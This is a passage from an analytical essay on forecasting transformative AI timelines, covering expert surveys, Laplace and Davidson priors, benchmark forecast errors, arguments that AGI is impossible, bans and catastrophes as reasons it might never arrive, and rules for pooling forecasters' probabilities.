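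By 2006, opinion had become far more pessimistic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a poll taken at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. The poll asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The wording was demanding, and the audience included students and philosophers, but the answers are still evidence against the claim that the field always promises AI within twenty years.

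Part of Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, can also now be checked. Their 170 respondents gave a median date of 2022 for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. No such AI existed by then, but an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so this counts only slightly against the forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked conference attendees in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do, and the median forecast for 2023 was 40%. Nobody can score this forecast properly without an agreed list of tasks. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many long-range forecasts were likewise too vague to judge.

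### What collections of predictions can show

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the best-known study of the predictions as a group. It started from a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dated predictions to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that people should dramatically increase their uncertainty about any AI date. They had expected poor results because experts tend to judge badly without feedback, and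 most people who predict human-level AI get none. Their data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they used recorded how each prediction had been reached, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. Ray Kurzweil, Good and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field:

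| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted a wait of over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build AGI were the least likely to predict very late dates. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it could succeed soon. The data can't separate these explanations.

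AI Impacts also removed duplicates and survey averages from the database, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions from before and after 2000 give similar waits for human-level AI. The six made before 1980 do look unusually optimistic, since all of them fall below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But six public statements are a poor guide to a whole field, and public statements in the database predict human-level AI about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people do. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the collected forecasts come from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and one series of interviews.

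Forecasters can keep predicting human-level AI in about twenty years, decade after decade, without being biased, though the pattern looks suspicious. Someone who believes the hazard rate is constant, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, will predict the same wait every year until it arrives. She would in effect be admitting that she can't tell whether the field is getting closer.

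A bigger problem with any list of failed predictions is that, until human-level AI exists, a forecast date can prove too early but not too late. Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in 2040 and that a hundred forecasters in 1960 chose dates spread evenly before and after that year. By 2026 dozens of those dates would have passed, even though the group had no bias. The failures since 1957 therefore can't establish that forecasters in general lean towards early dates. They do show that the people who gave narrow ranges were overconfident.

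### Turning seventy years of failure into a probability

AI research has gone about 70 years without reaching its goal, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72, or 1.4%, chance of success in the next year.

The chance of failure next year is then 71/72. If that happens, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73, and so on. Almost everything cancels when we multiply these fractions, so the chance of no success in the next k years is 71/(71 + k). That chance is 75% for 2050 (k = 24) and 49% for 2100 (k = 74). This tail also shrinks very slowly, and would still hold 7% of the probability by the year 3000.

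The calculation uses only the number of years and the fact that none of them produced human-level AI. It doesn't account for how many people work on AI, how much compute they have, or AI's progress by 2026, such as reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, identifies a further problem with Laplace's rule, which is that it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which it shouldn't. The chance of AGI within ten years rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

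Davidson asks what someone would believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He replaces the 50% first-trial probability in Laplace's rule with one based on how long ambitious technologies usually take to develop. For a one-year trial, he favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and failures count as heavily as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n).

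The next table applies this formula to 70 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI next year | After 2050 or never | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 75% | 49% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 88% | 70% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 94% | 83% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

A more sensible starting assumption thickens the tail, but the failures themselves add surprisingly little to it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Most of the 94% comes from the assumption, made before any research began, that AGI would probably take centuries. Davidson likewise concludes that past failure alone can't justify giving AGI a very low chance in the next few years.

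The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also defines a trial as a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly when he wrote, so many trials would fall within a few years. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are based on researchers' work and 15% if they are based on compute. These figures rise to 12%, 25% and 28% if the first-trial probability is high and the count starts in 2000, roughly when as much compute as a human brain uses became affordable.

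Davidson combined the three kinds of trial and gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. This produced a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which leaves 80% for later dates or never. His low and high estimates for 2100 leave 95% and 65%.

These figures for 2100 depend partly on an assumption that compute trials would slow down. Davidson assumed that spending on the largest systems would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stay there. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30 billion, so a permanent limit of $1 billion now looks much too low. With higher spending, there would be more trials this century and a thinner tail.

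A reader's comment under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of independent trials. He argues that the first-trial probability expresses how long one expected AGI to take, since a value of 1/300 means even odds within about 300 years. He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its annual probability of AGI was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

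This defence works if the result is a starting point for someone who then looks at the evidence. Davidson intended it that way and left out any judgement of how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought that including the state of existing systems would lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were very far from it. Most forecasters now think it would raise the estimate.

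### Recent forecasts that were too slow

A forecast about a particular test, unlike a forecast of AGI, can prove too early or too late before AGI arrives. Recent forecasts of this kind have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, and forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on its AI questions.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from an AI Impacts survey with what happened. AI reached language and programming milestones earlier than researchers expected, but was late on robotics and some games. Researchers expected that in 2026 AI would write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm, and give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020,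 but neither had happened when Asterisk made the comparison.

This run of underestimates is fairly new. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

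In late 2025, experts on the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

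A comment on the institute's post says that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had already covered three different problems. The experts were too cautious, but the gap between 14% and 33% is only about three problems.

Epoch AI reviewed a different set of forecasts, which 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

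| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
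| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Its revenue forecast was off by almost half, and it expected far more public concern than there was. So people who expected rapid progress were not consistently surprised by it, at least on benchmarks. The large underestimates came mainly from broader groups of experts and from superforecasters.

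### Whether a benchmark surprise brings transformative AI closer

Some early AI researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. When a computer beat the world champion, general intelligence did not follow, because the methods that won at chess were of little use for anything else. Today's systems are far more general than chess programs, so the comparison isn't exact. But Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour neat tasks still applies. Epoch AI notes, for example, that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback, unlike research on a company's own vast codebase.

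The 2025 survey allows a rough test of whether benchmark progress is a good guide to when HLMI will arrive. If it were, people who expected HLMI by 2030 should have predicted the year's benchmark results better than people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year is a short test, but these results give little reason to prefer either group's dates. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AI will be transformative, as Lifland and Erdil do, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

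Revenue is closer than benchmark results to the effects that define transformative AI, since customers pay for work they find useful. It grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even this optimistic group had expected. That growth is better evidence for earlier dates than any of the benchmark results. But the $30 billion in revenue is only about 0.03% of the world economy, and growth from a small base doesn't show how far it can continue.

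How much a surprise should shrink the tail also depends on what the forecasters got wrong. LEAP's experts gave about a 60% chance that AGI would come after 2050 or never. If the coding result means that AI is five years ahead of their schedule but will progress at the pace they expected from now on, all their dates should be five years earlier, and the 60% falls to about 53%. If it means that progress is twice as fast as they thought and will remain so, the time left until each date halves, and the figure falls to about 35%. A single test score isn't enough to tell which is true, though several years of repeated surprises would favour the second explanation.

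### Later dates or wider distributions

Good's forecast of 1959 shows what went wrong more clearly than most, because he stated his uncertainty. He expected a wait of 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. If that factor represents one standard deviation of a lognormal curve, he gave about a 0.1% chance to a wait of more than 67 years, which is how long it had been by 2026. With the same 20-year median and the spread of the unsure forecaster from the earlier illustration, the chance would have been 19%. An optimist with a wide distribution would have been only mildly surprised by the next seven decades. (Good did allow for a longer wait, since his range assumed success within a century, which he called only "odds on".)

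The errors are therefore a much stronger reason to widen a forecast's distribution than to shift it later. A forecaster who moved all her dates back because Simon and Minsky predicted human-level AI too early would be correcting for a bias that failed predictions can't demonstrate. She would also be ignoring the more recent errors, most of which were predictions of dates that proved too late.

Past failed predictions give more reason to widen a narrow forecast than one that is already wide. Ord, Kokotajlo and Alexander all treat a wait of about four or five times their median as plausible, and nothing in this history shows that range to be too narrow. The history counts more heavily against Amodei's near-certainty about 2030 and the narrow distribution of the confident forecaster in the earlier illustration.

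That forecaster could widen her distribution to allow for the possibility that she has misread recent progress as badly as the early researchers misread chess. Suppose she gives this a 10% chance and, in that case, uses Davidson's calendar-year estimate with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which implies a 92% chance of no AGI by 2060. If we treat AGI and transformative AI as the same event for simplicity, her probability that the foundation's programme begins before AI has transformed the world rises from 5% to about 14%. The 10% is a judgement that can't be derived from counting failed predictions. But at any weight above about 5%, most of her tail after 2060 comes from the chance that she has misread the evidence.

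## The probability that transformative AI comes after 2100 or never

The forecaster who widened her distribution allowed for the possibility that she had misread the evidence, but she didn't say what would keep transformative AI from arriving if she had. The reasons matter more for dates after 2100, because some would only delay AI and others would prevent it permanently. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. The corresponding figures for the Bostrom question in the 2022 tournament were about 25% among superforecasters and 15% among experts. Neither source breaks its figures down by cause.

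Part of this probability covers slow progress, in which transformative AI is possible and legal but takes another century. The rest covers the possibilities that it is technically impossible, that it costs more than anyone can ever pay, that governments ban it permanently, that a catastrophe ends the research, or that it arrives but people don't agree that it has.

### Technical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They think human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system. Since computers can only run models, they conclude that no computer will reproduce what the system does.

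Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on non-ergodic processes, in which the average for one case over time differs from the average across many cases at once. They use Ole Peters's example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Machine learning has a similar problem when the past is a poor sample of the future, because its guarantees require the data a system receives in use to come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human life never meets this condition.

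One objection is that the brain is a physical object, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical object. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is only a conjecture. They add that even if it were true, a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) answered an earlier, book-length version of the argument. He thinks it shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, because Landgrebe and Smith don't prove that other kinds of model would fail. He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. People cope with an unpredictable world without predicting it exactly, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

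Rapaport's point about perfection is especially strong for transformative AI, which doesn't have to resemble a human mind. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the mind is entirely material. So at least one physical system can handle new situations, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. The lack of a guarantee that a machine will cope with new situations also doesn't mean that it will fail in them.

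Recent systems also make a nearby limit seem unlikely. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best ones complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while those in 2023 could only complete tasks that take experts a few seconds. They still fail some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Landgrebe and Smith distrust test results in general, partly because OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited from a well-known coding benchmark. But they concede that bad tests don't prove AGI is impossible.

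Few forecasters have estimated the probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson started from a 10% chance that it can't be built. He did not take existing AI systems into account, and a forecaster who does has reason to go lower. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% of researchers thought nobody could build AGI.

### A requirement too expensive to meet

A task can be possible in principle and still need more time or data than anyone will ever have. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove this about building human-like AI through machine learning. They imagine an engineer who has error-free data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer only has to find a program that behaves as a human might somewhat more often than it would by chance, and the method doesn't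 have to work every time.

The proof shows that if Ingenia's task were easy, a problem known to be hard would be easy too:

1. In the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples of questions and answers. Either some small program predicts the answers perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which.
2. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.
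3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the samples and test the best resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise it would not.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They think any system built "within the next few decades or so" is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

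Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap at step 3. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data, where it could fail even if it learns from human behaviour successfully. If the proof worked, it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they already do. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark images from light ones.

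Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players follow the rules of chess, for example), and learning methods succeed by exploiting structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. They could argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including some whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that the task might be much easier to learn if the data included the written steps. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI impossible.

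His objection defeats the proof, but AI could still be too expensive for more ordinary reasons. Cotra's model, for example, assigned a 10% probability to compute requirements far above all her biological estimates. But cost is a better reason to expect transformative AI after 2100 than to expect it never, since a system that nobody can afford in 2100 may be affordable in 2200. Cost would rule AI out permanently only if progress in both chips and algorithms ended for good.

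### A lasting ban

Training the most advanced systems takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are hard to hide. After a frightening enough disaster, governments might agree to control both. But to delay transformative AI past 2100, they would have to keep the controls in place for over seventy years in every country able to build it. Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the computing power a violator needed.

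Suppose that a worldwide ban began in 2026 and had a 3% chance of breaking down each year, an invented figure. Its chance of surviving until 2100 would be about 10%. If the yearly chance of breakdown were 1%, its chance of surviving would be just under 50%. A forecaster also has to multiply these figures by the chance that governments agree on such a ban.

Ordinary regulation is more likely to delay AI's use than to prevent it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that if AI takes more than ten years to spread through knowledge work after AGI, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years. He expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no government approval, and that success would help it win approval elsewhere.

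The pauses and appeals of 2026 also concern short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Companies and governments could do all of this and still build transformative AI within a few years.

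Even a complete two-year halt would hardly change the far tail. If it moved all of the confident forecaster's dates back by two years, her probability of arrival after 2050 would rise from 11% to 13%, and after 2100 from 0.4% to 0.5%. The pauses are evidence that companies will interrupt training after an accident, which makes a longer halt somewhat more plausible, but they are very weak evidence about whether a ban could last a century.

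### A catastrophe that ends research

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy the chip industry and the universities that train researchers. Any survivors would probably keep books, machines and some of the knowledge, and they might resume AI research after decades or centuries, so only a permanent collapse belongs under "never". The catastrophe must also come before transformative AI, which excludes disasters that AI causes after transforming the world.

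The chance of a catastrophe coming first therefore depends on how long AI takes. If the catastrophe has a constant yearly probability c and AI has a constant hazard rate h, that chance is roughly c/(c + h). If c is 0.1%, for example, the catastrophe comes first about 1.3% of the time for the invented forecaster with a constant hazard of 7.4%, and about 9% of the time with a hazard of 1%. So a person who expects AI soon should give less probability to this kind of "never" than someone who expects a long wait, even if they agree about the dangers of war and disease.

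Respondents to the AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecasts exclude this risk. A war that ended research would clearly break this assumption. A worldwide ban on AI research probably would too, though the questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) doesn't mention bans. Anyone using the HLMI forecasts for planning therefore has to account for both risks separately.

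The full automation questions lack this condition, but both versions are about feasibility, so a law that prohibited only the use of the technology should not affect the answers to either.

### A threshold nobody agrees has been met

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about agreement among panelists, so LEAP's 20% includes futures where AI has transformed the economy but most panelists think it still falls short in one or two occupations.

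Disagreement of this kind is already common. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that "by reasonable standards" AGI exists now, while Landgrebe and Smith think it will never exist.

A precise definition helps, but even with LEAP's fairly precise one, people could argue about whether a system outperforms the best professionals in, say, psychotherapy or diplomacy. If AI has already overturned science and the economy, the programme faces the same disruption however the panel votes, so the foundation should remove these disputed cases from its estimate of late arrival. Nobody has published what share of the 20% they make up. The opposite error is also possible, since the panel could agree that AGI exists decades before it transforms anything.

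### Adding "never" to a survival curve

Let p be the never-probability, and let S0(t) be the survival curve a forecaster would draw if she were sure that AI would arrive eventually. Her full survival probability is

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S0(t)

If transformative AI never arrives, it is certain to be absent at time t, which gives the first term. If it eventually arrives, it is still absent at time t with probability S0(t), which gives the second term.

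For example, if p = 10% and S0(2050) = 30%, then S(2050) is 10% + 90% × 30%, or 37%. If 2050 passes without transformative AI, only those 37 percentage points remain. "Never" makes up 10 of them, so its probability rises to 27%. If S0(2100) is 5% and transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then, the probability of "never" rises to 69%.

She would learn less from the wait if she had expected AI later. With S0(2050) = 60%, the same 10% would rise only to about 16% by 2050. If AI has not arrived by then, someone with short timelines should therefore be more willing to conclude that it faces a permanent obstacle, because she had considered other explanations for the delay less likely.

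By 2050 she would also know whether a ban or catastrophe had happened. Suppose that 6 of her original 10 points for "never" were for technical limits or cost, and the other 4 were for a ban or catastrophe before 2050. If neither a ban nor a catastrophe has happened, she can drop those 4 points. That leaves 6 points for "never" and 27 for a later arrival, so her probability of "never" is 6/33, or about 18%.

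The formula also shows how much a fitted curve can understate the late tail by leaving out the chance that transformative AI never comes. If the confident forecaster adds a 5% chance of this to her lognormal curve, it raises her probability of arrival after 2050 or never from 11% to about 15%, and her probability of arrival after 2100 or never from 0.4% to 5.4%.

The same correction applies to the newest AI Impacts survey, where about 40% of the probability for HLMI falls after 2050. If a planner gives 5% to a ban or catastrophe that stops AI for good, the probability of HLMI coming after 2050 or never rises to 43%. S(t) always includes p, the probability of "never", so a forecaster who gives 20% to "after 2100 or never" can't consistently give more than 20% to "never".

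### What each kind of "never" is worth to a funder

The foundation can't treat p as a single number when it values its programme, because how much good the programme would do depends heavily on why transformative AI never came.

| Reason | World in which the programme pays off | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits or permanent high cost | Ordinary progress continues, with AI that falls short of transformative | Full |
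| Lasting ban | Society functions, perhaps with strict controls on computing | Full or nearly full |
| Permanent collapse | Few people or institutions remain to benefit | Little or none |
| Disputed threshold | AI has transformed the world without agreement that it qualifies | The same as if AI had arrived |

"Full" means the value the programme would have without a transformation. Existing AI may still change that value, since systems that can do days of research work could make some of the programme's staff unnecessary or help it finish sooner.

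Suppose two foundations both give "never" a probability of 10%. One assigns 8 percentage points to technical limits and 2 to collapse, and the other does the reverse. If their programmes keep their full value under technical limits and lose all of it in a collapse, "never" adds 8 percentage points to the first foundation's chance of full value and only 2 to the second's. A published tail of 20% after 2100 could therefore add a great deal or very little to the expected value of a slow programme, and a funder can't tell which from the forecast alone. The ranking would differ for a programme designed for a collapse, such as a store of seeds and technical manuals, because it would do most of its good in those worlds.

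## How methods of combining forecasts thicken or thin the tail

A foundation that consults several forecasters has to combine their answers into one probability, and the rule it chooses can double the probability in the far tail. Suppose three hypothetical forecasters give probabilities of 5%, 20% and 70% that transformative AI arrives after 2050 or never, and 1%, 8% and 40% that it arrives after 2100 or never.

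### Four rules and their results

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. If S1(t) to Sn(t) are the survival probabilities of n forecasters with equal weight, the pooled one is

S(t) = [S1(t) + … + Sn(t)]/n

The median across forecasters is simply the middle value of S1(t) to Sn(t) at each date.

Logarithmic pooling uses a geometric mean. For a yes-or-no event it works on the odds, o = S/(1 − S), and the pooled odds are

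o = (o1 × … × on)^(1/n)

The three forecasters' odds of late arrival are 0.053, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is 0.031, the cube root of that is 0.31, and odds of 0.31 correspond to a probability of 24%.

It is also possible to average dates. If Qi(u) is the date by which forecaster i gives arrival a probability of u, the pooled date is

Q(u) = [Q1(u) + … + Qn(u)]/n

This rule requires a complete curve for each forecaster. Fitting a lognormal curve through each forecaster's two answers gives median waits of about 1.6, 4.5 and 51 years from 2026. These average 19 years, so the pooled median is 2045.

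| Illustration | After 2050 or never | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|
| The three forecasters | 5%, 20%, 70% | 1%, 8%, 40% |
| Linear pooling | 32% | 16% |
| Median | 20% | 8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 8% |
| Averaging dates (lognormal curves) | 44% | 18% |

The three rules that work on probabilities give results that differ by a factor of 1.6 for 2050 and 2.1 for 2100. The gap grows because the forecasters disagree more about the later date. Their highest answer is 14 times the lowest for 2050 and 40 times for 2100, and an ordinary average depends mostly on the highest answer. The third forecaster supplies 82% of the linear pool's tail after 2100.

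Averaging dates fails when any forecaster gives "never" enough weight. Suppose the third forecaster puts 30 of her 40 percentage points after 2100 on "never", and the other two put none there. She has no date for any percentile above her 70th, so the average has none either, and the combined forecast gives "never" the same 30% that she does. In a panel of a thousand, one member who gave "never" more than 50% would leave the panel without a median date. In the three-person example, linear pooling gives "never" 10%. The median gives it zero, and so does logarithmic pooling, because it multiplies the forecasters' probabilities and a single zero makes the product zero.

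### Why the pooled hazard falls

Linear pooling also changes the shape of the tail. In an invented example, two forecasters get equal weight. The optimist thinks the hazard rate is 15% a year indefinitely, and the sceptic thinks it is 1%. If a hazard h acts continuously through the year, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht).

The two hazards average 8% today, and a constant hazard of 8% would leave a 15% chance of no arrival after 24 years, in 2050. But the linear pool leaves 41%, because the optimist's curve has dropped to 3% by then and the sceptic's only to 79%. The pooled hazard is

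h(t) = [S1(t)h1 + S2(t)h2]/[S1(t) + S2(t)]

so each view counts in proportion to the probability it has left.

| Years from now | Linear pool: not yet arrived | Constant 8%: not yet arrived | Weight on the sceptic | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% | 67% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 56% | 45% | 80% | 3.8% |
| 24 | 41% | 15% | 97% | 1.5% |
| 74 | 24% | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 1.0% |

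A group's combined forecast can therefore have a falling hazard rate even though no member's own forecast does. This is reasonable if the foundation doesn't know who is right, because each year without AI surprises the optimist more than the sceptic, so the foundation should come to trust the sceptic more.

Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, found much the same for forecasts of the first hard freeze of a Nordic autumn. One of their methods, hazard blending, combines the hazards directly, counting only the simulated forecasts in which the freeze has not happened yet. It usually gives a curve close to the linear pool's.

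Logarithmic pooling does not have this effect. Apart from constants that cancel out, the geometric mean of the two views is e^(−0.08t), the curve of someone certain that the hazard is 8%. Neither the optimist nor the sceptic believes this. The chance of arrival after 2100 is 0.3% under this method, compared with 24% under the linear pool.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a parallel argument about discount rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). A discount rate sets how much less a benefit is worth today for each year it is delayed. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth either $37 or 9 cents today, which averages about $18. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give less than $2. The $18 average corresponds to an effective rate of 1.7%, which falls towards 1% over longer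 periods because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average.

Christian Gollier later pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values makes the effective discount rate rise over time, so economists argued about which average was right. Timelines don't have this problem if exactly one view is correct. By the rules of probability, the chance that AI has not arrived by 2050 is then the average of the chances under each view.

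### The dispute over averaging odds

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling for this kind of case, in which one expert has taken everything into account and nobody can tell which. Its main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the resulting probabilities don't add up to 100%. Applied separately to each period for the three invented forecasters, the rule gives 76% for arrival before 2050, 12% for between 2050 and 2100, and 8% for after 2100 or never. These total only 96%, even though one of the three outcomes must happen.

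One reader replies that the results can be rescaled to total 100%. The essay's author answers that the probability of an event would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked. This can matter a good deal for timelines. Pooling the optimist's and the sceptic's odds for 2050 alone gives a 24% chance of late arrival, while pooling their complete curves gives 15%.

Supporters of logarithmic pooling point out that it gives the same result whether the foundation pools the forecasts before or after the forecasters update on new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters think a piece of news should halve the odds of late arrival. The geometric mean of odds gives 14% in either order. Linear pooling gives 19% if the foundation pools before the update and 23% if it pools after. But this mismatch arises because the weights stayed equal. If the foundation also shifts weight towards the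 forecasters who had thought the news more likely, linear pooling gives 19% either way. Logarithmic pooling keeps its weights fixed, which is also why its hazard didn't fall in the example with the optimist and the sceptic.

Their other main argument is that extreme forecasts carry information, which linear pooling mostly ignores. If the first forecaster lowers her probability for after 2100 from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool stays near 16%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 8% to under 2%. The drop is an improvement if she has learned something, but a serious error if she is overconfident. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises the second possibility, arguing that one unreliable source can move the average of log odds by any amount because log odds are unbounded.

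A simulation described in the comments on the essay shows when extreme forecasts deserve more weight. In it, a probability changes over time, and each expert sees it at a different, unknown moment. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities. Something similar could be true of AI researchers who have seen unreleased models. Their knowledge is mostly about the next few years, though, so the foundation could explicitly give their forecasts more weight for near dates.

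### Does linear pooling make the tail too thick?

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall below her 10th percentile 10% of the time, below her 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts is always too spread out. The proof is short:

1. For each outcome, record the probability that a forecaster had given to values up to and including it. If she is calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12.
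2. The linear pool's number for an outcome is the average of the forecasters' numbers.
3. Unless the forecasters' numbers always agree, their average varies less than they do.
4. Outcomes therefore land near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, and in its tails too seldom.

This is a reason to expect a linear pool's tails to be too thick, but only if the individual forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that individual forecasts are often too narrow, in which case linear pooling helps by widening them. Early AI researchers' forecasts were certainly too narrow. Nobody knows whether today's are, and even AI's arrival would provide only one data point for checking them. The theorem also concerns the spread of the whole distribution, so it can't show that the right tail itself is too thick.

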